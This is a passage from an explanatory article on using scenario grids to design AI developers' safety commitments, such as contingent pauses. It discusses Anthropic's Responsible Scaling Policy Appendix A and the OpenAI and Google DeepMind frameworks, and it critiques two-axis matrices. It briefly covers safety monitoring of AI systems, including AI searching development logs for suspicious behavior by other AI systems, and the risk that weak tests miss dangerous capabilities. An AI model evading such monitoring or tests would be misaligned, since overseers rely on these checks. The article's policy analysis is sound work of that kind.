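Other values for the disputed loss give results in between:

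| Loss from pausing alone in fast/weak | When the contingent pause beats the unconditional one |
|---|---|
| 8 | If *q* is below 0.4 |
| 7 | If *q* is below 0.2 |
| 6 | If *q* is below 0.2 |
| Below 4.75 | Never |

Two colleagues who disagree about pausing can use this table to see whether their disagreement affects which promise they should choose. If one puts the loss at 6 and the other at 7, both should choose the contingent pause, provided the developer is wrong about its rivals less than 20% of the time. If one puts it at 4 and the other at 8, they may need different promises, and they can't use the grid to settle who is right. Both can still reject public goals on their own, which have a worst regret of 5 in either case. That rejection depends on the 7 in fast/strong. If it were 4, and the disputed loss were back at 8, public goals would tie with the unconditional pause.

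### Signposts, preparations and forecasts

DPMC also recommends using the test to identify outside events that should trigger a change of policy, and to decide on that change in advance. For the contingent pause, the worst mistake is to misjudge careful rivals when progress is fast. Audits take time to arrange, so the developer should ask for them while progress is slow. If it waits until new models are arriving every three months, several more may arrive before the audit results do.

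Wright and colleagues point out that many different chains of events can lead to the same future, so signposts based on the opening events of one scenario may give a team a false sense of security. In the invented fast/weak scenario, a rival releases its models as soon as training ends. But the same future could arise if a careful rival fired its safety team, or if a new company that never had one caught up. The developer therefore needs to keep checking who its close rivals are and what safeguards they have.

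Some preparations are worth making in every scenario. The developer can build safeguards earlier, which makes any pause shorter, and practice stopping a training run before it has to do so in an emergency. It can also commit to a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on competitors, as Anthropic has done for chemical and biological weapons, according to GovAI. These steps may make a promise to pause easier to keep. If they cut the loss from pausing alone in fast/weak from 8 to 7, the worst regret of the unconditional pause would fall from 2 to 1.

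Someone still has to carry out these preparations. Wright and colleagues describe a project in which senior people from several organizations accepted personal responsibility for a shared list of actions. Months later, there was little or no sign that they had followed up.

Finally, the test helps to find the narrower questions that Convergence Analysis would put to forecasters. In the invented example, forecasting how careful rivals will be if progress is slow would be a waste of effort, because every promise in the original table is then within one point of the best. Knowing whether rivals would join a pause if progress were fast and at least one of them had weak safeguards would be much more useful. Suppose the loss from pausing is 2 if they join and 8 if they don't. If the chance of their joining is above about 54%, the expected loss falls below 4.75 and the unconditional pause is the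 best promise at every *q*.

Forecasters might agree that the chance is closer to 10% than to 90%, even if they can't tell 50% from 58%. Rivals' responses to Anthropic's November 2026 pause on general releases will provide only limited evidence, because a company can stop releasing new models and keep training them.

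## What scenario-based plans have AI developers published?

AI developers publish very little of their internal planning, and no developer is publicly known to have derived its safety commitments from a two-axis grid. The closest example is a short table in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that lists three scenarios about competitors and what the company will do in each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published parts of similar reasoning. A European code of practice also calls for "scenarios" from developers, but in a different sense.

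Most published policies contain if-then commitments but no scenarios. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for severe risks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, outlines what the policies require when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic asked for a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with unintended goals to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind sent its response plan to internal safety councils, and OpenAI had an advisory group evaluate the model. These rules specify who must be convinced, but they don't change with what is happening in the rest of the world.

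### One factor at three levels

Anthropic's first published scenarios had a single driving factor. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, asked how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe and described three possible answers:

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are largely enough. The main dangers are misuse and social disruption. | Help developers to train useful systems and show that they are safe. |
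| **Intermediate** | Catastrophe is plausible, but a lot of focused scientific work can prevent it. | Identify the risks, then find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. |
| **Pessimistic** | Nobody can reliably control systems much more capable than people. | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and raise the alarm so that the world can stop dangerous systems from being built. |

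The essay argued for a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three scenarios, and did not say which scenario was most likely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists six areas of this research, including the study of models' inner workings and tests for dangerous failures. The research would make models safer if it worked, and repeated failure would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic also wrote that signs of the pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so developers should assume they could be in it until they had good evidence that they weren't.

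That is a sensible burden of proof, but the essay named no test result that would count as good evidence either way. The same gap remains in 2026. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, then adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He gives no signpost that would let an outsider tell when the company should change its mind.

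Anthropic has since used scenarios more openly to study employment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes several for 2030. In the most extreme, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, mostly by replacing workers, and unemployment reaches almost 12%. Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, told Axios that such modelling is valuable partly because it makes scenario planning possible. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic has also advised the US government on what to do at three levels of unemployment. So the company knows the method, but the plans it has published this way are mostly for governments to carry out.

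### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the scenarios that bind the company itself. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026, and made some of its commitments depend on its competitors. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

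| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead** | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead. |
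| **Competitors have strong safety measures** | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | It will match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed until it does. |
| **General upleveling** | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay anything. |

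These are closer to the conditions in a contract than to the scenarios that GO-Science's workshops produce. They have no dates, they don't explain how the world reached that point, and two of them could apply to a developer at once. This form makes them easier to apply, but it also means that nobody outside Anthropic can see which futures the company imagined when it wrote them.

General upleveling is the least demanding scenario and the only one whose conditions don't mention highly capable models. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, partly to compete for staff. Here, Anthropic promises to try to copy theirs. Because of the cost condition, Anthropic has no duty under this scenario to adopt a rival's expensive safeguard if it would cost Anthropic even more.

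### What counts as "highly capable"?

Both scenarios that can require a delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. This threshold is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and is likely to accelerate further.

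Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years' progress in one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. A year at double speed would contain two such improvements, for a total of 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress, because progress also depends on other things.

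Anthropic writes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic has had to keep revising this signpost as it learns what it was trying to measure, a problem that a team running a workshop would recognise.

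The pace is also hard to measure. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. The gap of 0.03 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

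In its November filing, Anthropic based its determination on the models it expected to build. The pace of progress is measured across a series of models, but the test in Appendix A is whether Anthropic has, or will "imminently" have, one highly capable model. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive, so an outsider can't tell whether the conditions about Anthropic now hold, let alone those about competitors.

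### Appendix A on a grid

The grid below is an interpretation, because Anthropic doesn't arrange its scenarios on one. It assumes that Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model.

| | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | No such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear lead** | Delay as needed until there is a strong safety argument or the lead is gone | The same promise |
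| **No clear lead** | Delay as needed until Anthropic's safeguards match its competitors' | No promised delay |

The two cells in the top row are the same because, if no competitor has a highly capable model or will soon have one, there are no safeguards that Anthropic could be asked to match. The table thus works more like two questions in order, first whether Anthropic has a clear lead and then, if it doesn't, whether all the competitors that matter are careful.

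If even one competitor is careless, the answer to the second question is "no". The invented developer defined its weak pole the same way, but in Appendix A the rule has a less welcome effect, because one careless competitor anywhere in the world is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match all the careful ones.

The bottom right cell also covers uncertainty about competitors. Both promises to delay require positive evidence, either that competitors are behind or that they are careful. When that evidence is missing, the policy directs the company to use its best judgment. If every competitor were careful but secretive, the company would probably end up in the same cell as if they were reckless.

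The policy partly fills this cell. In April 2026, after readers pointed out that the policy's wording could be clearer, Anthropic stated explicitly that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The current text says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. Employees and the public therefore know that a pause is possible, but they couldn't say Anthropic had broken a promise if it didn't pause.

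The promise in the top row can also expire. Suppose Anthropic has a clear lead, can't yet make a strong safety argument, and stops while its competitors keep working. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant, even without the kind of "clear evidence" about competitors that it needed for the promise to start. If one of those competitors has weak safeguards, Anthropic then moves to the cell with no promised delay.

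The length of such a delay depends on the size of Anthropic's lead and on the meaning of "soon", which the policy doesn't define. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor four months behind counts as "soon" having a comparable model, the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario may never apply. Otherwise, the promised delay would last about four months.

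That might be enough in the intermediate scenario of *Core Views* if researchers were close to a solution, but not in the pessimistic one, where no amount of work produces a strong safety argument. Anthropic would delay until it lost its lead, and Appendix A would not require it to keep delaying after that. The difficulty of safety was the only factor in the 2023 scenarios, but neither axis here represents it. It matters only because it affects how long Anthropic would delay, and competitors can cut that delay short.

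Anthropic has already slowed down by more than the table clearly required. Lotz reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals fit what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. Amodei's stated reasons concern Anthropic's own readiness, not what its competitors have, so both measures look like the voluntary caution that the policy allows. They are good evidence that a company may pause without having promised to. The table is also a limited guide to Anthropic's behavior, because nobody could have predicted a six-week delay from it.

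### The plans that don't depend on competitors

Appendix A takes up less than a page of the 21-page policy, and most of the rest applies in every scenario. For each capability threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's own plan differs a great deal from its recommendation for the industry. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or other AI systems. It will also fund ambitious security research and test its models' alignment. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing a model, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could cause one by misusing a model. Anthropic's own plan consists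 mainly of work it can be sure of doing, while the industry recommendation calls for a result that Anthropic says it can't commit to achieving alone.

Two kinds of public document track this work. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had launched its first security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The October 2026 Roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The stated reason is that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research itself moves too fast. The pace of research is the invented developer's first axis, which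 Appendix A leaves out.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover the models it has released and some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as a limitation that capabilities or behavior might change suddenly as models get larger. Because the report covers particular models on a particular date, it tests current safeguards more than promises about the future.

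One rule for these reports does cover the cell with no promised delay. Anthropic might conclude that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but decide to continue, partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

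Where Anthropic hasn't promised a pause, it has promised an explanation and a higher level of approval. This could matter, since the prospect of giving an embarrassing explanation is a deterrent. But the public may not see the full explanation. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing some of the forecasts for future models, which readers would need to judge the November determination.

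### OpenAI starts from the opposite default

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under these requirements, a model that reaches "High" capability, for instance by giving amateurs significant help to create known biological threats, needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release.

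Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. OpenAI's requirements apply from the start, but OpenAI can loosen them when it has evidence that a competitor is careless. If neither company knows what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's ordinary requirements still hold, but Anthropic's promised delays don't apply.

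OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe, because model releases are public and outsiders can try to get past a model's filters. But the trigger doesn't cover a competitor's unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous ones in a fast scenario.

The clause has a more serious weakness if several companies adopt it. If one of four developers carelessly released a dangerous model, the clause would allow the three careful ones to lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level. All three would still be "more protective", but one company would have lowered the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

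### Google DeepMind plans from assumptions

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It did not list specific cases.

The company's fullest account of its expectations about the future is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the paper focuses on systems that match at least the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It plans on five assumptions:

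- Developers will keep using broadly the current methods, with more computing power and better algorithms.
- AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could make progress accelerate.
- Capabilities won't make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them.

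Because powerful AI might arrive soon, the paper favors safety methods that developers could quickly add to their existing training methods. These safety methods would still be useful if powerful AI arrived later. A scenario planner would reach the same conclusion by testing research plans against an early and a late arrival.

Unlike the others, the last assumption, that capabilities grow smoothly with effort, must be true for the plan to work. Researchers can then test a safeguard on today's models and expect to learn something about slightly stronger ones, but if capabilities jump suddenly, a safeguard that passed every test may fail on the next model. Shah and colleagues give evidence for smooth progress but don't work out a second plan in case they are wrong. Anthropic's August report at least lists a sudden change among its limitations, but it doesn't include a plan for one either.

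Stating assumptions has an advantage over most scenario sets because critics can challenge the assumptions one by one. Someone who accepts the first four but doubts the fifth knows which parts of the research agenda to worry about. It is harder to say what evidence would count against a table of conditions such as Appendix A.

### What the European code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write "systemic risk scenarios" for each serious risk they identify, describing how a model could lead to harm. A scenario about biological weapons, for instance, might describe the steps an attacker takes, from getting past a model's filters to releasing a pathogen.

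Such a scenario helps a developer choose tests and safeguards, since each step is a chance to stop the attacker. Unlike Appendix A, it doesn't vary the state of the world, so a developer could write good risk scenarios for every threat without considering what it would do if a competitor were a year ahead.

The code deals with the future mainly through forecasts. Developers must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. If the invented developer estimated that the next tier was 6 to 18 months away, it would know roughly how much time it had to build safeguards, but it would still need scenarios to decide what to promise if its rivals got there first.

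The estimates could also show which scenario a developer thinks it is in, but the public may not see them. Developers give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A regulator that received estimates from several companies could compare them, which no company can do alone.

### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, has repeatedly graded developers' plans. The "existential safety" category of its AI Safety Index covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI at or above human level. No company scored higher than a D in this category in July or December 2025. Anthropic had the best overall grade in December, a C+.

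In the evidence for the December edition, the Future of Life Institute found no explicit Anthropic strategy for ensuring that such systems were aligned or under control. It credited the company with regularly updating its research and planning, and cited the three futures in *Core Views*. That distinction seems fair, because *Core Views* describes what Anthropic would work on in each future but not how the work would succeed.

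The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), whose grades predate Appendix A, gave its lowest overall grade, a fail, to xAI (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Under Appendix A, such a result would matter to Anthropic if any of the three were about to build a highly capable model, because Anthropic could then hardly claim strong evidence that all its competitors were careful. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in a single edition of the index, so a developer that checked its rivals' safeguards once a year could easily be out of date.

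The institute's reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans weren't scenario-based, and none of the companies had said in advance what would lead it to reverse its ban, whereas a contingent commitment has to name its conditions.

GovAI thinks Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It hopes other developers will copy both documents, but worries that they will instead use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

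## Do the four scenarios hold together?

The invented developer chose between its promises by comparing how each did in four scenarios. That comparison is only useful if the scenarios are reasonably representative of the futures the developer might face. Critics of two-axis grids doubt this for several reasons, some more serious than others.

### When one axis predicts the other

Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 0.5 to fast progress and 0.5 to weak safeguards at a close rival. If knowing the pace of progress wouldn't change its estimate of how careful its rivals are, the axes are independent, and each scenario has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

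Now suppose that fast progress does leave rivals less time for safeguards, so weak safeguards have a probability of 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Their overall probability is still 0.5, so each axis looks as uncertain as before when the team scores it separately. The four scenarios, however, are no longer equally likely:

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
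| **Fast progress** | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

Two of the scenarios are now nine times as likely as the other two, but the grid gives all four equal space.

*N-factorial scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard fix from a 2011 guide by George Wright and George Cairns. If a team finds one of the four combinations implausible, it should conclude that the two factors aren't independent, merge them into one axis and use a third factor for the other axis.

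This rule would miss the developer's problem, because a one-in-twenty chance is unlikely but hardly implausible. It can also raise false alarms. If two independent outcomes each have a 10% chance, both will occur only 1% of the time, which a team might well call implausible.

Merging the two axes could also do harm. The new axis would run from "slow and careful" to "fast and careless", so the fast/strong scenario would disappear. Public goals had their regret of 5 in that scenario, which was the main reason the developer rejected them.

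The unlikely scenarios can still be coherent if the axes are linked, and planners can build such links into their stories. *Whole genome sequencing in oncology* describes a project whose researchers thought that considering interdependent factors separately would cause bias. They started each scenario with one development and added two or three consequences. A developer could do the same by treating hurried safeguards as a consequence of fast progress. It would then have to explain why safeguards stay strong in the fast/strong scenario.

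If the 0.9 is right, the link lets the developer guess its rivals' safeguards from the pace of progress and be right 90% of the time without audits. But all its mistakes will fall in the two unlikely scenarios. In fast/strong, it will always assume that a rival is careless and carry on, with a regret of 5. The earlier calculation with *q* assumed the same chance of a mistake in every scenario, so a low average error rate is less reassuring than it looked.

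### What the other factors would change

The developer scored six driving factors. If each has two possible outcomes, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and each of the grid's four cells stands for 16 of them. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, planners usually give a single best guess for the uncertainties they consider less important. *A scenario-planning approach to human resources for health*, a study of community pharmacists in Portugal, used only two driving forces. Other forces would have produced different scenarios, and the study concedes that using only two may have produced "a set of arbitrary scenarios".

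The developer's most serious omission is the reliability of safety tests, which tied for second place in its scoring. If the outsiders checking its rivals use poor tests, every rival could pass with filters that attackers can easily bypass. The developer would then believe it was in the fast/strong scenario when it was in fast/weak.

Poor tests would also undermine the developer's own promises, because it relies on tests to judge whether its safeguards are ready. If the safeguards always pass, the developer will never pause, whichever of the three promises it has made. Both kinds of pause promise will then have the same losses as public goals, so every entry in the regret table will be zero. Tests that wrongly fail safeguards would make the developer pause unnecessarily.

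A team that noticed this would look for a promise that doesn't depend on test results. It might choose a fixed wait before using any new model internally, similar to Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait. It might also spend more on better tests. The four scenarios would not have prompted either idea.

Defenders of the method reply that the two axes were never meant to cover everything. *Researching the future*, a project on human genome editing, uses the matrix as a framework for exploring other uncertainties. Facilitators proposed several matrices, and participants debated which would produce the most dynamic interactions between the extremes. Comparing several matrices is an easy way to find out how much the choice of axes matters. But looking for "dynamic" combinations probably favors dramatic stories over less dramatic ones, such as a test missing a dangerous capability.

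The scaffold reply also depends on somebody doing the extra exploring. The developer could go through its four scenarios twice, once with reliable tests and once with poor ones. For three promises, that would take 24 verdicts instead of 12. Covering all 64 combinations would take 192 verdicts, so planners who want to keep many factors often use software.

Outsiders can help a team notice what it has left out. Wright and colleagues describe a technique in which a company's experts and outside experts rate the same factors for impact and uncertainty. A factor is a "blind spot" if the insiders rate it significantly lower on both. People who design safety tests may trust those tests more than outsiders do, so this technique might have caught the developer's omission.

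### Poles that don't divide up the future

Roth and colleagues argue that the two poles of an axis should be mutually exclusive, so that no future belongs to both, and jointly exhaustive, so that every future belongs to one. They find that most grids fail this test. Their main example is a 2022 grid about digital technology. One axis runs from a government that leaves markets alone to one that actively builds new systems, and the other contrasts two styles of management. A centrally planned economy fits neither pole of the first axis. Treating each of the four poles as a separate yes-or-no question gives 16 scenarios, including ones where both poles of an axis are true and ones where neither is.

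Some of the sixteen combinations may not be worth considering, but the test is still useful. The invented developer's axis for rivals' safeguards passes it, because either every close rival does everything required or at least one doesn't.

That axis has a different problem. It combines three safeguards into a single rating of strong or weak. A rival counts as strong only if it blocks dangerous requests, protects its weights and allows outside checks, so seven of the eight possible combinations count as weak. A company with excellent filters and security that refuses to let auditors in falls in the same column as one whose weights are already for sale. The team had a reckless rival in mind when it gave pausing alone in fast/weak a loss of 8, and that number is probably too high if the rival is merely secretive.

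Bundling can also happen when a team fills in the quadrants. In an example from UNDP, high social cohesion and fast adoption of technology produce a "thriving, inclusive digital society". Neither axis is about inclusiveness, and a cohesive society can still exclude people.

The developer's other axis isn't exhaustive. Its poles are new models every three months and every twelve, so a world where they arrive every six belongs to neither. How much this matters depends on how long safeguards take to build. If they take five months, the developer can keep up with a six-month pace, as it does when progress is slow, but if they take eight, it falls behind, as it does when progress is fast. From the poles alone, the team would learn only that its safeguards start to fall behind at some pace between three and twelve months, and the real pace may well be in that range.

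The team could instead divide the axis at six months so that every pace belongs to a row. But this would put five-month and seven-month paces in different rows, although they are more like each other than like either original pole.

Van der Enden and colleagues deliberately used extreme opposites in their quantum internet project to get participants to reveal hidden assumptions and say what they liked and disliked about each world. A moderate future would probably provoke less argument. But a developer testing a promise needs to know the pace at which it can no longer keep that promise, and extremes alone can't show that.

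### Is there a believable way to get there?

A scenario grid can include a future that could never happen, even when the ends of each axis are well defined. Shell's planners used such a future in 1972 to show managers how many miracles one hopeful scenario required. A developer that doesn't notice that a scenario is impossible will test its safety commitment against conditions it will never face.

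The fast/strong scenario is the most questionable of the four invented scenarios, because the team never explained why no close rival jumps the queue for outside testers.

Wright and colleagues review problems like this across "intuitive logics", the family of scenario methods that includes the two-axis grid and relies more on group discussion than on calculation. They cite critics such as Henry Mintzberg, who compared scenario analysis to a scattergun because someone who speculates about enough futures might hit the right one. Wright and colleagues judge the basic method by six standards, such as whether it involves everyone affected and challenges participants' beliefs. They find it weakest in its theoretical basis and in getting people to act on the results.

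One repair they report is to look for four kinds of cause, a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. The basic method mostly looks for events that trigger other events. For fast/strong, a fuller account might look like this:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | A possible explanation for fast/strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficient** | An event that brings about a later one | Criminals use an AI model in a major attack, and large customers start to demand outside testing. |
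| **Material** | What something is made of, and sudden changes in it | Testing still depends on a small number of human specialists, so a queue forms when models arrive faster. |
| **Formal** | Laws and other structures that help or prevent action | A new law forbids release without an outside tester's report. |
| **Final** | The motives of people with power | Every rival's leaders expect to lose more by breaking the law than they would gain by releasing early. |

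The last row is the hardest to believe. The penalty would have to be larger than the profit from a three-month head start and apply to every close rival, including any in other countries. The team should rewrite the scenario if it can't explain how that might happen. An explanation would also give the team a good idea of what to ask governments for.

Another repair, the "backwards logic method", starts with extreme futures in which the organization fully achieves its objectives or fails badly, and traces them back to the events that triggered them. The invented developer might start with a future in which a terrorist uses its model in an attack even though the developer kept every promise. For that to happen, the model must have had a dangerous capability, and the safeguards against it must have failed or never existed. The team would soon ask why the tests had shown no problem, which would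 lead it back to the factor it had dropped.

Wright and colleagues also suggest having another sub-group attack each scenario once it is finished. In the basic method, each scenario usually goes to a different sub-group, but sub-groups from the same company are likely to think alike. In a 1989 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, groups that argued in a structured way rated their decisions higher than groups that sought consensus. The participants rated their own decisions, so this is only weak evidence that the decisions were better.

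Junior staff may still be reluctant to call a senior manager's favorite scenario impossible. A Delphi survey avoids this problem by letting experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds.

These repairs seem sensible, but the review's favorable assessment of them is not independent, because some of its authors helped devise them. All the repairs also add work to a method that is popular partly because it is quick.

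### A grid or four frames

How serious these objections are depends on what planners think the matrix is for. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) describes two interpretations, which can be found even among planners from the same school. One treats the matrix as a grid whose axes measure where a future lies on two scales, so every future should have a place on it. The other treats it as a set of frames, where each quadrant offers a different way of seeing the situation and the axes mainly help planners find four different ones. The paper finds advantages and drawbacks in both, and warns that the method is harder than it looks.

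The assessment below applies their distinction to the four objections, and is an interpretation rather than their own finding.

| Objection | If the matrix is a grid | If it is four frames |
|---|---|---|
| **The axes are linked** | Serious, because some cells may be almost empty | Minor, unless two frames turn out to be much the same |
| **Important factors are missing** | Serious, because very different futures share a cell | Still a problem, because all four frames may have the same blind spot |
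| **The poles are vague or bundled** | Serious, because nobody can tell where a future belongs | Minor, because a rough contrast is enough to start a discussion |
| **A quadrant has no believable path** | Serious, because testing a plan there is a waste of time | Less serious, because an impossible future can still expose a bad assumption, as it did at Shell |

A planner can therefore avoid much of the criticism by treating the matrix as a set of frames. The invented developer can't, at least after it has chosen the contingent pause, because it must then be able to say which column it is in. Any contingent commitment has this problem, including the ones in Anthropic's Appendix A. Frames may help a team think of a promise, but the team then needs the precision of a grid to write down when the promise applies.

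### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Planners have argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios since companies first used them. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how a team at General Electric under Ian Wilson produced four scenarios for the American consumer market and gave each a probability. Wack's team at Shell refused to assign probabilities, and a colleague recalled Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Wilson later joined the consultants at SRI International and stopped using probabilities too.

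The strongest argument against the four scenarios is that nobody has a complete list of possible futures. If each has a probability of 0.25 and someone thinks of a fifth, their probabilities have to shrink to make room for it. The team also can't know how many more futures it has failed to imagine.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed asking how hard it is to believe in each outcome instead. Levels of disbelief don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a fifth future can leave the ratings of the other four unchanged. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* argues that Shackle's approach supports scenario planning's focus on plausible, extreme outcomes. In *The siren call of probability*, Derbyshire (2017) extends the criticism to subjective probabilities, which come from experts' judgment instead of observed frequencies. He doesn't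 reject probability altogether, and sets out criteria for using it appropriately.

Opponents also have practical reasons. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible, but they rarely agree on how likely it is. Once a scenario is labeled "most likely", managers may ignore the others, including an unlikely one that would do the most damage.

Millett's best argument for assigning probabilities is that people don't treat scenarios equally anyway. In more than 100 projects, he found that teams and executives were drawn to the scenarios that interested them most, which often reflected wishful thinking. Asking them for probabilities makes them consider likely futures they dislike and give reasons that colleagues can criticize. Millett managed a software tool that calculates such probabilities, so he is hardly neutral, but his observation fits Bishop and colleagues' report of clients who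 almost always picked the middle scenario.

Millett recommends using probabilities when a team has enough time, understands how to update them as new information arrives, and works in a culture that values numbers. An AI developer probably meets at least the last two conditions.

Scenario planners judge likelihood even when they don't assign probabilities. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program points out that any serious use of a scenario presumes it is at least likely enough to be worth people's time. Planners who leave out an alien invasion, for example, have made a rough estimate of its probability. *Polyscene* (2026) defines a scenario as plausible if it can happen, and says plausibility doesn't rank the scenarios in a set. By that standard, a future with a probability of 0.05 is as good as one with a probability of 0.45. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) tentatively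 suggests that the field could soften the division between planners who rely on plausibility and those who use probabilities.

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing a quadrant with the story written about it. The fast/weak quadrant might have a probability of 0.45. If the story adds five details, each with an independent probability of one half, its probability is 0.45 ÷ 32, or about 0.014. Wright and colleagues warn that writing a story tends to make it seem more likely than it is, so a team could easily give the story the quadrant's probability. The quadrants' probabilities add up to 1 only if the poles cover every possibility, and the developer's poles for the pace of progress do not.

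If the team divides that axis at six months and assumes that its original losses still hold, it can check whether probabilities would change its decision. It multiplies each loss by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results:

| Promise | Expected loss if all four scenarios have 0.25 | Expected loss if the axes are linked (0.45 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional pause** | 4.00 | 4.80 |
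| **Public goals** | 4.75 | 4.55 |
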